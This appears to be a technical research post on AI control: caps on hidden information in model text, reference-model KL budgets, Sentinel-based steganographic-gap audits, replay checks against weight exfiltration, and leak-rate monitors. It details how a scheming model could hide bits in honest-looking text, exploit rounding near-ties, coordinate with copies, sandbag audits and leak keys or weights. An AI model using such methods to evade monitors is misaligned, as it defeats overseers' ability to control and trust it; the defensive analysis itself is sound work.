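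## What does a smaller reference model fail to see?

A model that is better than Q at some task writes differently from Q, even when its text contains no hidden information. Any limit that lets this text through must allow for the difference, and a model can use that allowance to encode hidden bits.

### The allowance for honest work

Text from an honest model P has an average surprisal of H(P) + D(P‖Q) under the smaller reference model Q. Suppose, for example, that P is a capable model with 0.8 bits of entropy per token and its text averages 1.3 bits of surprisal per token under Q. The 0.5-bit difference is D(P‖Q), which comes partly from P's better answers and partly from its different wording habits.

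A perplexity cap then has to allow at least 1.3 bits per token, which is a perplexity of about 2.5. By the counting bound, a 1,000-token text that passes can hide up to 1,300 bits. In practice, the cap has to be even higher to avoid false alarms.

A dishonest model that keeps to the honest distribution gives equally good answers and can hide 800 bits in those 1,000 tokens. If it sacrifices answer quality, it can hide more, up to nearly 1,300 bits if Q's own entropy is close to 1.3 bits per token. The developer allowed the extra 500 bits to make room for the model's skill, but a surprisal score can't distinguish skill from hidden data.

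A sampling-distribution budget measures only divergence, so it must allow 0.5 bits per token, and it limits the hidden information to 500 bits.

Both limits get looser as models improve. Suppose the next model also has 0.8 bits of entropy per token, but its text averages 1.6 bits per token under the same Q. The perplexity cap then has to rise to 1.6 bits and the sampling budget to 0.8, although the new model's honest text is no more varied than the old model's.

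### How far apart real models are

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, scored many open models on the same 96 web pages. They took the pages from an August 2026 crawl so that few of the models would have been trained on them. They report each model's loss, the average surprisal of the text under that model. The table below includes only base models.

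Losses per token aren't comparable between models that split text differently, so researchers usually compare losses per byte. Bits per byte equal bits per token times tokens per byte (*Byte Language Models*, 2026). *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that even the loss per byte depends on the tokenizer, so small differences between model families mean little. The table converts everything to tokens of 4.8 bytes, the average for the Qwen models on these pages. The figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B is derived from percentages in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' calibration tests.

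| Model used as reference | Surprisal of web text, bits per token | Excess over DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million parameters | 4.07 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.87 | 1.56 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.41 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 2.74 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 2.59 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2.53 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2.36 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.31 | 0 |

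Within the Qwen2.5 generation, the smallest model is 1.13 bits per token worse than the largest. The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro is only 0.22 bits, and the improvement wasn't steady, since V3.1 did slightly worse on these pages than V3. The difference is more than a bit per token when the comparison goes back to Pythia, a family of research models from 2023.

If a capable model wrote web pages the way people do, a perplexity cap would have to allow 3.4 bits per token with the larger Pythia model as the reference, but only 2.5 with DeepSeek-V3. A more recent reference therefore allows a tighter cap, but it is also closer in ability to the model under suspicion, and the developer may have less reason to trust it.

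On human text, the gap can't grow forever, because no model's average loss can fall below the entropy of the text itself. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that entropy at about 2.2 bits per token in these units, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.3. They find that making a model ten times larger removes 36% to 51% of its excess loss above that floor, depending on the model family, so a fixed reference falls behind quickly at first and then more slowly. For the larger Pythia model, the gap to any future model should level off at about 1.2 bits per token, or 1.6 if the entropy is at the low end of the range.

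That ceiling doesn't apply to text that the capable model writes itself, where it may use knowledge and habits found in no human text. The divergence D(P‖Q) is an average over P's own text, whereas the difference between two losses averages the same log ratio over human text. The two averages can be far apart, as models that differ only in their random seed show. Such models have nearly the same loss, so the difference in loss is close to zero, but they still disagree about individual tokens. For Delphi, a family of research models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the disagreement among three copies with 9.7 billion parameters each. Their figure implies a divergence of roughly 0.2 bits per token between any two copies. (For predictions this close, the divergence is about twice their corrected measure of spread.)

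An honest model that is similar to the reference model and no more capable might therefore use 200 bits of a sampling budget in 1,000 tokens of web text, or 0.2 bits per token. The 0.1 bits per token assumed earlier for an honest model looks optimistic, at least for independently trained models. Chat models might use fewer bits because they have much less entropy per token, but these measurements don't cover them.

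The disagreement is also larger at tokens that are hard to predict, and it shrinks more slowly there as models grow. It can be several times as large on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs as on ordinary web text, so a budget that suits everyday prose could be far too small for an honest model doing mathematics.

Models disagree less when they share part of their training. In experiments with small byte-level models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a model partway, then continued training two copies of it on the same data in different orders. By their fitted formula, copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independent models would. A developer who starts the new model from the reference model's weights might use less of the budget for the same reason, although nobody has tested this for a model that then becomes much more capable.

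### Noise to one model, structure to another

The product of 4,817 and 6,093 is 29,349,981. Suppose the smaller model can estimate the first two digits but gives all ten digits equal probability in each of the last six places. The six correct digits then have about 20 bits of surprisal under the smaller model. A model that can multiply is nearly certain of every digit, so its entropy over those six digits is almost zero, and nearly all of the 20 bits are KL divergence between the two models.

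The reference model gives the correct digits the same probability as any other six digits. A writer could replace them with a six-digit coded message and the surprisal would still be 20 bits. The monitor can check these digits with a calculator, but there may be no such check for a long proof or an unfamiliar program. The monitor then can't tell whether the surprisal comes from skill or from a hidden message.

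A difference in ability can even replace a shared key. Two copies of the capable model could each solve a hard problem in the prompt and use the digits of the answer to scramble and unscramble a message, without ever exchanging a secret. A monitor that couldn't solve the problem would see only random-looking choices, though it could still read the message later if it found the answer.

Shannon's mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so it can't describe this situation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader, known as usable information or V-information. V is the set of predictors available to the reader (it has nothing to do with the variance V in the earlier formulas). For a text T and some unknown fact Y, let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest average surprisal of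 Y that any predictor in V can achieve after reading T, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest without T. Then

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If a message is much longer than the key that encrypts it, the ciphertext still contains information about the message in Shannon's sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could try every key. For a reader with ordinary computers, the usable information is practically zero. If V, the set of functions the reader can use, contains every possible function, usable information reduces to Shannon's measure, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes in restating the theory.

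Usable information breaks two rules that the earlier bounds relied on. Decrypting a text increases the information that a reader can use, although no processing can increase the Shannon information in it. Xu and colleagues also list as a limitation that their measure, unlike Shannon's, doesn't satisfy H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X) in general. A developer therefore can't multiply a per-token budget of usable information by the length of the text to get a total.

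The caps in the previous sections are in Shannon bits and hold no matter how capable the sender and receiver are. Usable information instead measures how much of a text's content the monitor can read.

### Is a reference for innocent reasoning circular?

A monitor needs a standard for what innocent text looks like before it can infer that an unusual text hides something. Anwar and colleagues object that a standard for innocent reasoning is circular, because it needs samples already known to be innocent. They add that normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods, so a standard taken from one model may not fit another. They show a chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 with very strange word choices, and they can't say whether it is encoded or a harmless quirk.

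They also point out that even a perfect reference model cannot detect a scheme with zero divergence. So they propose measuring what readers can do with a text instead of how likely the text is. If the text hides something useful, reading it should improve decisions more for a receiver who knows the code than for a reader who doesn't.

Their method compares the receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, which they call the Sentinel. The auditor picks a task with known answers, such as a maths problem or a question about what a program does, and a way of scoring them. Each model attempts the task with and without the text. Let I_rec be the best average score the receiver can reach with the text minus the best it can reach without it, and let I_sen be the same gain for the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is

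Δ = I_rec − I_sen

and dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised gap is 0 when the text helps both models equally and 1 when it helps only the receiver. When the score is the log probability of the right answer, each gain is V-information as Xu and colleagues define it. Anwar and colleagues mostly use accuracy instead, because log probabilities are hard to compare between models and depend partly on style.

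### What the experiments found

Because current models hide information poorly, Anwar and colleagues added the codes themselves. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B generated reasoning about maths problems, general knowledge questions and sequences of coin flips. The receiver got the original reasoning, while the Sentinel got a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the Sentinel was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them in cipher.

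A more realistic test used reinforcement learning to teach models codewords for the coin flips. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". Reading the second model's reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and the first model's by 37, so with the first model as the Sentinel, the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29. With a Sentinel trained without codewords, it was 0.92. When the Sun and Moon model was the receiver, the gap for the Sentinel trained without codewords was 0.70. The Sentinel lacked two codewords in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so counting unknown words doesn't predict how much a reader will miss. The first model could presumably guess "East" and "West" from the pattern.

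Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 samples of reasoning written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model wrote programs with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the Sentinels tried to recover the secret from its reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was larger for Sentinels based on GPT-5 than for those based on GPT-4.1, the sender's base model, so in this case the older model decoded the reasoning better than the newer one. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models share tendencies that help with decoding, or that the newer model has stricter guardrails.

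Sentinels also worked out the codewords more often when they had to reason longer about the coin-flip texts, and the gap shrank. A small paraphrasing model rewarded for reducing the gap learned to rewrite the coded reasoning so that the Sentinel could use it, and the gap nearly disappeared.

The gap depends heavily on the task. Rot13 leaves numerals unchanged, so when the maths was written in digits, a Sentinel could use the reasoning to predict the answer no matter how much of the reasoning was in cipher, and the gap stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being in a test.

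In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries. In the training data, the right decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, so the model learned to write negatively about one group and positively about the other. Both the trained model and an untrained Sentinel got about 88% of the decisions right from the summaries. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the code was public and so not steganographic. However, the normalised gap was −1, because the summary improved the receiver's accuracy by 11 points and the Sentinel's by about twice as much. Both ended at the same accuracy, so the gap is negative only because the Sentinel started lower.

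### When a positive gap means only a weak reader

A reference model that is older and smaller than the sender makes a poor Sentinel, because the definition assumes similar ability. If the Sentinel is too weak to follow an honest argument, the text helps the receiver more than the Sentinel, and the gap is positive even though nothing is hidden. A weak Sentinel can also make the gap negative. In the Rot13 test, this happened with a 3-billion-parameter Sentinel when little of the text was in cipher, because the Sentinel solved fewer problems unaided and gained more than the receiver from reading the reasoning.

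Anwar and colleagues encountered a false gap in another loan experiment, which used six codes for the applicant's nationality. The codes used capital letters in headings, numbered or dashed lists, the word "employment" or "job", active or passive sentences, invented risk categories, and favourable or unfavourable readings of the same facts. Receivers trained on each code made every decision correctly, while the Sentinel got between 48% and 74% right. An honest reading of the finances would get about 70% right.

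The largest gap, 52 points, was for the headings, an obvious code. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap fell to 35 points. So about a third of the measured gap came from the Sentinel's difficulty with an unfamiliar style, not from hidden information.

The same experiment tested paraphrasing. A mild paraphraser erased only the code in active and passive sentences, while an aggressive one did much more damage to the codes in formatting and wording. But even after aggressive paraphrasing, receivers read the two codes based on meaning with 95% and 100% accuracy. The aggressive paraphraser also damaged important content in 16% of the summaries checked, sometimes by turning annual expenses into monthly ones.

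Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists even with very capable Sentinels, hidden information is a more likely explanation than a weak Sentinel. A developer that distrusts its most capable models can't easily follow this advice.

### Other limits of the steganographic gap

The gap measures how useful the hidden information is for the chosen task, not how many bits it contains. This is sensible for finding dangerous messages, because one decisive bit can produce a large gap. But thousands of irrelevant bits may produce no gap, so a gap of zero puts no limit on the amount of hidden information.

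Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, a sender can hide a message that produces no gap on any of them but a positive gap on some other task. The message only has to be unrelated to every answer on the list. They call for a set of tasks based on concrete threats. This seems reasonable, but a sender has no reason to limit itself to threats the auditor has thought of.

A second theorem covers audits that lack information the receiver has in deployment. Suppose the receiver needs one bit, "act" or "wait", and the sender flips it whenever a second, random bit is 1. The second bit might depend on a file that exists only in deployment. In the audit, even a receiver who decodes the text gets a random bit that doesn't help with the task, so the gap is zero. In deployment, the receiver can use the file to undo the flip and recover the instruction.

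The method also misses messages that have an effect only after the audit ends, and it depends on getting the best performance out of both models. If the auditor's prompts bring out less than the Sentinel can do, the measured gap will be too large. A receiver can make it too small by deliberately underperforming. Anwar and colleagues argue that such a receiver would have to guess how well the Sentinel does, because ignoring the text altogether would look suspicious. They add that the auditor can make the guess harder by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret.

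### The case for a fixed yardstick

The circularity objection is strong against a monitor that treats unusual text as evidence of a code. High surprisal under Q may come from hidden bits, better mathematics or odd wording habits, and Q's probabilities alone can't distinguish these causes.

The objection is much weaker against a cap. The counting bound holds whether or not Q writes like an honest model, and the bound on the sampling distribution holds for any Q that doesn't depend on the hidden message. An old model with fixed weights also has the advantage that everyone who runs it gets practically the same numbers.

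Anwar and colleagues similarly write that fixing the Sentinel in their own measure to a well-chosen class of readers, such as human overseers, would give a stable standard, but the result would still be relative to those readers.

When the reference model fits poorly, the developer still has to allow for the divergence that honest work produces. On the web-text figures, a developer using the larger Pythia model might have to allow at least 1.1 bits per token of sampling divergence for a model that improves on it as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. That is 1,100 bits in a 1,000-token answer, which is within the range of 300 to 1,600 bits that chat models could hide with no visible divergence. With DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, the difference in loss suggests an allowance of about 220 bits for the same answer, and the disagreement between independently trained models might roughly double that.

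A fixed reference model therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Its cap remains valid, but honest work needs a growing share of it. The developer can tighten the limit again by occasionally replacing the reference with a newer model, provided the developer has some other reason to trust that model.

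## How can a budget be enforced on a running model?

A sampling-distribution budget caps the number of hidden bits only if trusted software applies it at every token. The software has to run the capable model and the reference model on the same text, compare their probabilities for the next token, and draw the token. An outside auditor can't do this without the developer's help, because it requires the capable model's probability for every possible next token.

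The two lists also have to cover the same tokens. If one model has a single token for "mistrust" and the other needs two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token, so the developer should train the new model with the old model's vocabulary. A small reference model adds little computation. The computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a reference with 7 billion parameters adds about 10% to the computation for a model with 70 billion.

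A capable model may also write private notes before its answer. If the budget covers only the answer, the reference model's context must exclude the notes, for the same reason that it must exclude a secret in the prompt. If the context includes the notes, the budget must start at their first token.

### Blending the two models

*To limit impact, limit KL-divergence* (Bostock, 2024) proposes building a KL-divergence limit into the sampler. At each token, the software blends the probabilities of the capable model and the reference model, giving the capable model as much weight as it can while keeping the blend's divergence from the reference model within the limit. It then draws the token from the blend.

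This example uses the toy reference model, a limit of 0.25 bits per token, and a blend that is a simple weighted average. If the capable model puts all its probability on D, the software can give it a weight of 26%, which raises D's probability from 12.5% to 35%. If it puts all its probability on A, which the reference model already writes half the time, its weight can be 57%, which raises A's probability to 79%. The software calculates the blend itself, so the capable model can't exceed the limit by misreporting its probabilities.

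Bostock uses the data-processing inequality to extend the limit from the text to the world. If the model can affect the world only through its text, everything that happens afterwards amounts to processing that text, so the future with the blended model can't diverge from the future with the reference model by more than the texts do. The limit doesn't cover other channels. For example, a server that can choose between a fast and a slow reply can send one bit per reply that no token budget covers.

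In Bostock's toy experiment, described earlier, the reward levelled off well below what the other model earned without a limit, even with the best possible use of a budget around the trained reference. That model had trained without a budget, and Bostock suggests that it could instead learn from the blend's output. This might teach it to diverge from the reference where it matters most, but nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy a real language model loses under such a limit.

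Bostock's main reservation is that the resulting limit on the chance of a catastrophe is weak. A commenter on the post similarly objects that even an action with odds of one in a trillion under the reference model uses only about 40 bits of the budget, the base-2 logarithm of a trillion. The commenter would instead allow only the reference model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%.

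That rule bans some rare actions, but it doesn't reliably ban the dangerous ones. If the reference model gives a dangerous action a probability of 1% and 198 harmless ones 0.5% each, the dangerous action is the most likely one, so the rule permits it. The rule also limits hidden bits poorly, because the capable model can choose freely among the permitted tokens. In the toy model, it permits all four tokens, so each token can carry 2 bits.

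A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* proposes a stricter blend for models that may be hostile, which caps the ratio of the two models' probabilities for every token. This is a max-divergence budget. With a cap of 2, a token that has a 1 in 1,000 chance under the reference model can have at most a 2 in 1,000 chance under the blend. But these ratios multiply over a text, so a particular 100-token text could be 2^100 times as likely as under the reference model. Keeping the max-divergence to 0.01 bits per token would require a cap of about 1.007, and the capable model could then hardly change anything.

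### A fixed limit or a running total

A small limit on every token can make a capable model nearly useless. In the example of the doctor choosing between two drugs, if the reference model gives each drug a 50% chance, a KL limit of 0.01 bits lets the capable model raise the probability of the right drug only to 56%. In the multiplication example, where the reference model gives each of ten digits an equal chance, the same limit lets the model raise the right digit's probability from 10% to just under 14%. Its chance of getting six such digits right then rises from one in a million to about seven in a million.

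A running total avoids this. If the model has 10 bits to use anywhere in a 1,000-token answer, it could use one of them to name the right drug with certainty. A running total also suits reinforcement learning, which tends to leave most of a model's token probabilities almost unchanged and alter a few a great deal.

Bostock considers letting the model vary how much divergence it uses at each step but worries that it could adapt to the tokens already drawn. At each step, the software calculates the divergence before drawing a token and deducts it from the budget, whichever token is drawn. By the chain rule, if the deductions can't total more than 10 bits in any possible text, the divergence of the whole text can't exceed 10 bits either, however the model adapts. When the budget runs out, the software gives the capable model no weight and samples the rest of the answer from the reference model.

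A limit on the running total, like a perplexity cap on a whole document, lets a dishonest model put all of its hidden bits in one place. Adding a looser limit on each token would prevent this, but it would also block some useful answers that depend on a single surprising word.

### A penalty during training

Developers already use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but for a different purpose. The model may find odd text that wrongly earns a high score, and the penalty discourages it from moving far towards such text.

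The post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* traces the history of these methods. Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015) limits how far the model's probabilities can move in one update, and PPO (2017) does something similar more simply. Both measure change from the model just before the update, so many small updates can still move it far from the original. GRPO, a 2024 method now common for training reasoning models, also penalizes divergence from a fixed reference model, which is closer to a budget.

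Even this penalty is an average over the prompts used in training. If a model diverges by 1,000 bits on one prompt in 10,000 and not at all on the rest, the average is 0.1 bits. Prompts that never come up in training don't count towards the average, and nothing enforces a limit once training ends.

A hidden message can also increase reward by more than the divergence penalty reduces it. If training subtracts 0.05 points for each nat of divergence and adds 1 point for a correct answer, the penalty for ten hidden bits can be as small as 0.35 points.

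Open training code shows that developers still use such penalties, though with less control over the result. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the original controller from 2019 raised or lowered the penalty's weight to move the measured divergence toward a target. TRL, a widely used training library, has since deleted its version of this controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed weight of 0.05. With a fixed weight, the final divergence depends on how much reward the model can gain by diverging. The leading laboratories publish too little about their training to show whether they do the same.

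A reader commenting on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* had the intuition that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain a model's long-term plans, so the model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead to cheating on its task. This is plausible because a plan may depend on a few choices that add little to the divergence of a long text.

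### Checking the sampler by replay

A run-time limit works only if the server samples tokens as the software prescribes. Rinberg and colleagues describe a way to check this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They consider an attacker who has taken over the server running a model and wants to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers.

Their check relies on the seed, a number from which the sampler derives all its random numbers. In the sampling method they test, the software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and writes the token with the highest total. The model, the text so far and the seed together determine that token, so a trusted machine with the same inputs should get the same one, and any other token counts as a mismatch.

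The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server replays a random sample. Replaying an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The attacker must not be able to tamper with the log or predict which answers the company will check.

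Replays don't match perfectly because computers round their results, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits. That order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers split at about 5% of the points where they could have continued differently. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 0.2%.

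The verifier therefore estimates how likely rounding errors are to have produced each mismatch. It classifies a token as safe if rounding errors are a likely enough cause, as suspicious if they aren't but the token is among the model's top few choices, and as dangerous otherwise. If four tokens would count as safe at some step, an attacker can hide at most 2 bits there by choosing among them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check limits an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information it could otherwise extract, slowing extraction by more than 200 times. The percentage appears to be relative to a free choice from the whole vocabulary, about 16 bits per token, so the remaining leak would be at most about 0.08 bits per token. They give the false-alarm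 rate as below 0.01 in the abstract but as 0.01%, which is 100 times lower, in the list of contributions.

The 200-fold figure probably overstates the benefit against a careful attacker. An attacker who used 16 bits per token would write gibberish, which a simple perplexity check would catch. An attacker who wanted normal-looking text from a chat model could hide about 0.6 to 1.6 bits per token, based on the entropy figures given earlier, so 0.08 bits is roughly an 8- to 20-fold reduction. The true leak may be lower than 0.08 bits, however, because that figure assumes the attacker can use every token the verifier would accept.

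Replay also doesn't detect information encoded in the model's own probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where revealing its weights is part of a model's intended behaviour. If the capable model's probabilities lead it to produce a word that carries a hidden signal, the trusted copy will produce the same word and the replay will match. A developer who distrusts the model therefore needs a divergence limit on its probabilities as well as a replay to check that the server sampled from them. The verification server could enforce the limit and perform the replay by running the capable model and the reference model and recalculating the blend.

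### The room that rounding errors leave

A verifier that tolerates rounding errors has to accept some mismatches. When the two highest totals are nearly equal, an attacker can write whichever of the two tokens encodes its message, because a mismatch there looks like a rounding error.

The number of such near-ties depends on how uncertain the model is. Suppose the verifier accepts the runner-up whenever its total is within ε of the winner's, with ε small. For the sampling method described above, the share of steps with a near-tie is approximately

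ε·(1 − Σp²)

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all tokens. The expression in brackets is the chance that two independent draws give different tokens.

With ε = 0.05, near-ties occur at about 0.1% of steps when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. They occur at 3.3% of steps on the toy model and at 4.9% when 49 tokens are equally likely. An attacker and a receiver who both know the seed can use each near-tie to send one bit, so the toy model's text would leak about 0.033 bits per token. The leak grows with the model's uncertainty but levels off at about ε bits per token as long as the attacker chooses between only two tokens.

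Neither the 2025 work nor the later tests directly measured how the leak varies with entropy. In one caption, Rinberg and colleagues attribute the slightly higher leak from a small Llama model to its lower entropy, but the formula predicts that lower entropy reduces the leak when the tolerance is fixed. The models may also differ in rounding noise, and more noise requires more tolerance.

Keeping the seed from the receiver reduces the leak much further. Rinberg and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the attacker can choose between two tokens at 2% of steps and has no choice at the others. If the receiver knows which steps these are, the text carries 0.02 bits per token. One of their theorems covers the case where the receiver lacks the seed and the attacker learns the next random number only after committing to the current token. Its printed formula seems to be wrong, because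 it gives 0.86 bits per token, far more than their bound for a less restricted attacker. If the other 98% of tokens look like coin flips to the receiver, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

This is a good reason to prevent users from choosing the seed, as Rinberg and colleagues also recommend, and to guard the seeds the company stores for replays.

### Detecting slow leaks

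Checking each token separately can miss an attacker who sends only a little hidden information in each answer, because that attacker may never produce a token that looks dangerous. It also creates many false alarms. In the tests described next, 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would give about seven false alarms.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) instead adds up weak evidence over many answers. For each answer, its monitor records whether a mismatch occurred at a step where the two highest totals were far apart, since rounding errors rarely cause such mismatches. The monitor uses seven distances and learns from honest answers how often each kind of mismatch normally occurs.

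The evidence starts at 1. If recent mismatches are no more frequent than normal, the monitor leaves it unchanged after the next answer. Otherwise, the monitor multiplies it by a number above 1 if the answer has a suspicious mismatch and by a number below 1 if it doesn't. The monitor sets the size of each change before it checks the answer. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, bets at fair odds and can't go into debt. The gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200. Allowing for errors in the learned rates, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only if the server was honest while the monitor learned the rates and later prompts are of the same kind.

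The monitor was tested on four models against two attackers. The first didn't know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The monitor caught it in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. By then the attacker could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits, enough for a short password at the low end and two 256-bit encryption keys at the high end.

The second attacker knew the seed and used only near-ties. The table shows how many bits per token this attacker sent at three tolerances, and the share of runs in which the monitor caught it within 250 answers.

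| Model | Honest mismatches | Tightest near-ties | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% of tokens | 0.007 bits, 0% caught | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |

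The wider tolerance was 2.5 times the tightest, and the rate rose by about the same factor, as the near-tie formula predicts. The attacker avoided detection most easily on the two models with the most honest mismatches. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and a rounding error might change which parts they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this as the cause. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could send about 2,100 bits in 250 answers without being caught in any run. All the runs for a given test reshuffle the same 250 answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much results would vary in a new deployment.

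For comparison, they applied Rinberg and colleagues' token classification and raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This rule raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest runs and never caught the attacker without the seed, who always picked tokens from among the model's top choices. But Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine token classifications into an alarm. A rule that also counted suspicious tokens would probably have done better, since this attacker produced many of them.

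Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest keeping the seed from an attacker by using an isolated sampler or a protocol in which the server commits to its choice before it learns the random numbers. Their attacks also relied on a receiver who could see the top tokens' probabilities. Some companies no longer provide these probabilities, which blocks this way of decoding, but an attacker could use a slower code that needs only the text.

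### How small leaks add up

The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 0.01 hidden bits per token, sending them takes 8 × 10^14 tokens. The table compares this with the number of tokens needed at higher rates and for a 256-bit encryption key, assuming a service that writes a terabyte of text a day at four bytes per token.

| Hidden bits per token | Tokens for the weights | Time for the weights | Tokens for a key |
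|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (any token allowed) | 5 × 10^11 | 2 days | 16 |
| 0.62 (entropy of Llama 3 chat) | 1.3 × 10^13 | 52 days | 413 |
| 0.08 | 1 × 10^14 | 400 days | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 8 × 10^14 | 3,200 days | 25,600 |

At 0.01 bits per token, stealing the weights takes almost nine years, and by then they would probably be worth little. Leaking the key takes only about 26 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the key may still be valid when the last answer arrives.

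Several copies of a model can also split a message between them. If each of 100 copies has a budget of 10 bits, a receiver who collects all their texts can learn up to 1,000 bits, while a user who sees only one conversation gets at most 10. A developer can therefore set a budget per account to limit what each user learns, as long as one person can't open many accounts. Identity checks help prevent that, and Rinberg and colleagues recommend them for heavy users.

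If the receiver can read every text, as another part of the same AI system might, the budget should limit the total across all texts. At 0.01 bits per token, the service in the table would use up a lifetime total of 1,000 bits in less than a second, and the reference model would write every answer alone after that. A total this small is realistic only for a system that writes very little or needs the capable model's help with only a few decisions.

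## How many hidden bits does a harmful plan need?

A sampling-distribution budget of 10 bits limits a text to 10 hidden bits. The harm those bits can do depends on what the receiver already knows and how likely harmful outcomes were under the reference model.

### Plans the receiver knows and plans it doesn't

If the capable model and the receiver share a numbered list of 1,024 plans, ten hidden bits are enough to identify any one of them. A 1,000-token answer can carry ten bits at 0.01 bits per token. The plans can be any length, because the text carries only a plan's number. If there is just one plan and the receiver knows which answer to check, one bit is enough to signal whether to start.

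Two copies of a model may not even need a prearranged list of plans. They have the same weights, so each can predict which plans the other would generate first.

If the receiver doesn't know the plan, the sender has to spell it out, which takes far more bits. The best base model in the earlier comparison averaged about 2.3 bits per token on web text. At that rate, a 500-token plan takes about 1,150 bits, or 115 answers of 1,000 tokens each at 0.01 hidden bits per token. A receiver that is a copy of the sender could predict more of the wording, so it would need fewer bits. At the 0.62 bits per token measured for Llama 3 chat, the same plan takes 310 bits, or 31 answers.

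### One well-chosen bit

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer can let someone else's program process confidential data without leaking it to the program's owner. If the program also writes the customer's bill, for example, it can hide data in the amount charged. Lampson suggested keeping the capacity of such a channel as small as possible if it can't be closed.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this may not help when the program and the owner can both reason. An ordinary program would not single out the most damaging part of a customer's record to leak. But two reasoning agents can each work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The bill then only has to carry a yes or a no.

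Schroeder de Witt accepts the limits on leaked bits and disputes only the inference that few leaked bits mean little harm. That inference is valid if the sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak, if the two agents have no shared way to single out a harmful fact, or if the channel's capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

With two copies of a capable model, a developer can't count on either condition about the agents. The condition on capacity is very strict. A yes-or-no fact that is true of half of all customers has 1 bit of entropy, which a budget of 0.01 bits per token allows after 100 tokens. A diagnosis that one customer in 1,000 has received has only 0.011 bits, which the same budget allows after two tokens.

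A single bit can also matter when nobody is leaking a secret. Suppose an AI system plans research projects and has to choose between two popular databases for each one. One database has insecure default settings. The system always picks it and gives true, sensible reasons, so every project has the weakness. If the reference model would pick each database half the time, each choice uses 1 bit of divergence.

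However, the reference model would have caused the same weakness in half of the projects anyway. One bit was enough only because the harmful option was already common. A rarer kind of backdoor might work only if an unusual line of code combines with a particular compiler bug and a particular hardware fault. If the reference model would write such a program once in a million attempts, writing it every time takes about 20 bits.

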